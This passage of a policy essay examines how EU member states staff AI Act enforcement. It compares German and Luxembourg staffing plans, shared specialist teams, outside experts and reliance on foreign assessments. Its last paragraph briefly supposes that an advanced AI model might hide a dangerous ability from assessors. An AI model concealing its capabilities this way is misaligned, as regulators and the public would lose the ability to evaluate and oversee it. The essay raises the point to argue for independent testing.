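Other counts differ. Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, lists 72 bodies in 30 European countries and finds that two-thirds of the countries spread the work among existing regulators. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, gives a far higher count, presumably because it includes many bodies that already check ordinary products. Sources also disagree about Denmark. The Future of Life Institute lists it as settled under a law in force since August 2025, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported a year later that the country had not yet named its supervisor.

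### More time before the hardest rules apply

In July 2026 the EU postponed the most demanding part of the authorities' work by publishing an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. Those rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. The EU delayed them partly to give companies access to technical standards first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

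Authorities already have some rules to enforce, such as the requirement that chatbots tell users they are talking to AI. A ban on AI systems that generate depictions of child sexual abuse or intimate images of people without their consent began on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's regulator.

The 16-month delay for stand-alone systems is shorter than the two to three years a former FDA official estimated it takes to train a device reviewer. If AI Act staff take as long to train, someone hired the day the amendment took effect will still be learning when the high-risk rules apply. An authority that starts with no specialists will therefore have to borrow some.

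### A large state and a small one

Germany published a detailed staffing plan in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the March bill for carrying out the Act. The plan gives the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecommunications and energy, 43 posts and about €13.5 million a year. About 33 of the posts are for regulatory work and the rest are for support. An earlier draft had included about 100 posts for regulatory work alone. Four other federal bodies would share about 31 posts. When the law took effect on 29 July, the agency announced it was taking a central role.

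However, most of the work falls to Germany's federal states. By the bill's estimates, the Act will cost public bodies €49 million a year, two-thirds of it in the states. The states' market surveillance would require the equivalent of about 170 full-time employees. State market surveillance officials already check products such as technical equipment and will now have to check the AI in them too. The estimates are rough, since federal agencies told the drafters they had no comparable earlier work to go by.

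For difficult questions, state officials can turn to a new coordination and competence centre at the Federal Network Agency. The bill allots the centre the equivalent of about four full-time employees. According to the bill, the centre will probably also need outside experts, because in-house staff often have broad knowledge but lack depth in particular areas of AI.

Luxembourg plans to use its existing staff. The bill in the Chambre des Députés' *8476 Dossier Complet* makes the data protection commission the default authority and gives seven other existing bodies responsibility for their own fields, partly to save money. The commission has about 85 employees for all its work, according to Chronicle.lu's *Government appoints new president commissioner of CNPD*.

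If Luxembourg matched the 43 posts at Germany's Federal Network Agency in proportion to population, it would have about a third of one post. But companies can sell the same AI products in both countries, so Luxembourg's officials may need nearly as wide a range of knowledge as Germany's.

Luxembourg's bill also requires companies to get approval before testing a high-risk system in real conditions, but approval is automatic if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days. The government says this supports innovation and follows the AI Act. An understaffed authority could therefore approve tests it should have refused, for example because its only specialist was on leave and nobody else was qualified to review the application.

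### Why one specialist is not enough

A hypothetical small authority handles 12 difficult cases a year, and each takes a specialist three weeks. That makes 36 weeks of work, and a full-time employee works about 44 weeks a year, so the authority hires one person.

Suppose four of the cases concern medical imaging, four concern language models and four concern security. An imaging specialist would be an expert on only a third of them and might not realise how much they were missing on the others. Nobody else at the authority could check their conclusions. If the specialist left and a replacement took six months to find, about six cases would have no specialist.

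Now suppose four such authorities consider their options together:

| Arrangement | Specialists | Weeks needed | Weeks available | Fields each authority can call on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each authority hires one specialist | 4 | 144 | 176 | One |
| Each authority hires one for each field | 12 | 144 | 528 | Three |
| The four authorities share a team | 4 | 144 | 176 | Three |

With the same number of people, the shared team covers three times as many fields as the first arrangement. Each field would need 48 weeks of work a year, slightly more than one person can do, so the fourth specialist should be able to work in more than one field.

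The German bill budgets about €190,000 a year, including overheads, for each new post at two technical agencies. At that rate, each authority would pay €190,000 a year for the shared team. Hiring three specialists of its own would cost €570,000 a year, and they would have little to do for most of it.

A team also copes better when people leave. If each specialist has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year, an authority with one specialist has a 20% chance of losing all its expertise. A shared team of four has a 59% chance of losing somebody but less than a 1% chance of losing everybody. This assumes that people leave for unrelated reasons, which was not true of the staff cuts at the FDA in February 2025. Specialists employed by four governments are less likely to be cut all at once than specialists employed by one. The governments would have to agree beforehand whose cases come first when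 several are urgent.

### Six ways to get help

The table compares a shared team with five other options. The costs, speeds and risks are judgements based on how each one works.

| Option | Cost | Speed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruit specialists who work remotely | A full salary | Months to hire, longer to train | A better-paying employer can recruit them remotely too |
| Share specialists with other authorities | Part of a salary | Perhaps a year or more, if it needs a new law or agreement | Larger members' cases come first |
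| Hire university researchers by the day | A fee for each case | Days, once a contract exists | The researcher has ties to the applicant |
| Send staff on a larger office's course | Travel and working time | Weeks | The course doesn't change their decisions |
| Use a shared list of questions | Almost nothing | Immediate | Nobody can judge the answers |
| Rely on another country's decision | Little for each case | Weeks | One mistake spreads to every country that relies on it |

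### Sharing and hiring people

The German government gave an argument for sharing expertise when it rejected a plan to divide market surveillance further. It expects a shortage of AI specialists and warned that separate authorities would compete for them while each built up the same knowledge. The problem would be far worse across the EU, where giving every authority one specialist would take about 2,000 people if CMS's count is right.

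Ireland made 15 existing bodies responsible for market surveillance and then created an AI Office to coordinate them. The office will give these bodies central access to technical expertise, according to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026). It had only a "skeleton staff" shortly before it appointed a chief executive, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’*. The 15 bodies will benefit only once the office has hired experts for them to consult.

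The German and Irish schemes share expertise within one country, which helps less if that country has few specialists. National authorities can also ask the EU's scientific panel for advice or propose joint investigations with the Commission. These options work better for unusual cases than for a steady flow of ordinary ones.

Remote recruitment lets an authority hire people who won't move. A former FDA official has said that hiring outside the Washington area filled gaps in the agency's knowledge. Remote work suits specialists with family or university ties elsewhere, but the authority has to compete with companies that also allow it and protect confidential files on computers far from its offices. The arrangement can also end suddenly. In January 2025, the Trump administration ordered many US federal employees back to the office.

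University researchers, such as the professors who advise Japan's patent office, may be the quickest source of help, and even a small country usually has some who work on machine learning. A regulator should sign contracts with them before it needs advice, including rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. In a small country, the only professor who knows a particular technique may already have advised the company that uses it. Regulators could reduce this risk if each kept a list of researchers whom the others could also consult.

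### Borrowing lessons and questions

In 2025 the Japan Patent Office ran a course for patent examiners from the Philippines. Such training is cheap for the visiting examiners' office, and the teachers have experience with many more applications than a small office receives. But visiting examiners may have nobody to ask once they return to work, while Japanese examiners can consult an AI specialist in their own office. The larger office could keep answering questions after the course, and the two offices could examine some of the same applications and compare results.

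A teacher's conclusions can also depend on local law. An examiner who learned Japan's approach to inventive step would have to check how far it matches Philippine rules. Technical lessons, such as what makes test data independent, transfer more easily.

In the United States, the GovAI Coalition wrote the questionnaire that some cities now send to AI vendors. A town without a data scientist can use it right away, and vendors may find it harder to refuse questions that many customers ask. But the town's staff still need expertise to judge the answers. The coalition's members could help by sharing vendors' answers and an expert's notes on them, as far as confidentiality allows. If a vendor claimed 95% accuracy to one city and 88% to another, staff in either city could notice the difference and ask about it without a specialist.

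Smaller US states have a similar arrangement for insurance. In 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, to which every state's regulator belongs, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI that lists the kinds of records a regulator may request. Alaska, Vermont and other states have issued bulletins based on the model, so they did not have to draft such a list from scratch.

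### Relying on another country's decision

Small patent offices and medicines regulators have long relied on larger ones. They do so to different degrees:

- Under the Patent Prosecution Highway, an applicant whose claims have succeeded at one office can ask another to examine the matching claims sooner. The second office can still refuse them.
- The African Regional Intellectual Property Organization examines patent applications for its member states. A member has six months to reject the result, so doing nothing means accepting it.
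- Medicines regulators in Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia began to assess some applications jointly in 2013. Each country still makes its own decision.
- A regional body in the Caribbean checks medicines that larger regulators have approved and recommends them to small states.
- Since 2024 Britain's MHRA has been able to approve some medicines within 60 days on the strength of a trusted foreign regulator's approval.

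None of these schemes was designed for AI, but they show that a country can use another's work and still make its own decision. The AI Act makes this easier within the EU by requiring market surveillance authorities to share the results of their risk evaluations and any action they take. If Finland has already evaluated a product, Luxembourg can start from Finland's findings.

The strongest objection to relying on another country's assessment is that every country that does so copies its mistakes. Suppose ten countries separately assess an unsound product and each has a 10% chance of accepting it. On average, one country accepts it and nine refuse, which gives the one reason to look again. If nine countries instead rely on the tenth, there is a 90% chance that none accepts the product and a 10% chance that all ten do. The average is still one false acceptance, but when the mistake happens,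 no country has refused the product and given the others reason to doubt their decision.

Separate reviews protect countries less than this calculation suggests, because ten authorities reading the same applicant data will often miss the same problem. Examiners in Europe and the United States both overlooked the conference paper on aortic pressure, although neither copied the other. A single review by strong specialists could therefore be safer than ten weak ones, but a country that relies on another's review must choose its partner carefully. In Lemley and Sampat's sample, a country that followed US decisions would have accepted hundreds of patents on inventions that failed at the European office.

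Another part of the objection is that the foreign regulator did not test the product under local conditions. Stroke-imaging software that works in large American hospitals may do worse on a small country's older scanners. An authority can accept the foreign assessment on most points and test only what differs locally.

For example, the foreign regulator's file might report a sensitivity of 90%. The local authority could run the program on 100 local scans that are known to show strokes, and investigate if it missed 17 or more. A program that performed as claimed would fail this check about 2% of the time. If its local sensitivity were really 80%, the check would catch the shortfall about four times in five, and at 75%, almost always. The authority would also need scans without strokes to check for false alarms.

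This solution is weaker for the most advanced general-purpose models. A model that hides a dangerous ability probably hides it everywhere, and a local test designed around scanners or patients would not find it. Small countries would be better protected if at least two large bodies assessed such models separately and published their disagreements. Small countries could still contribute tests in their own languages. A model's safeguards may work less well in Lithuanian or Luxembourgish than in English, and a regulator in London or Washington is unlikely to have many people who could tell.
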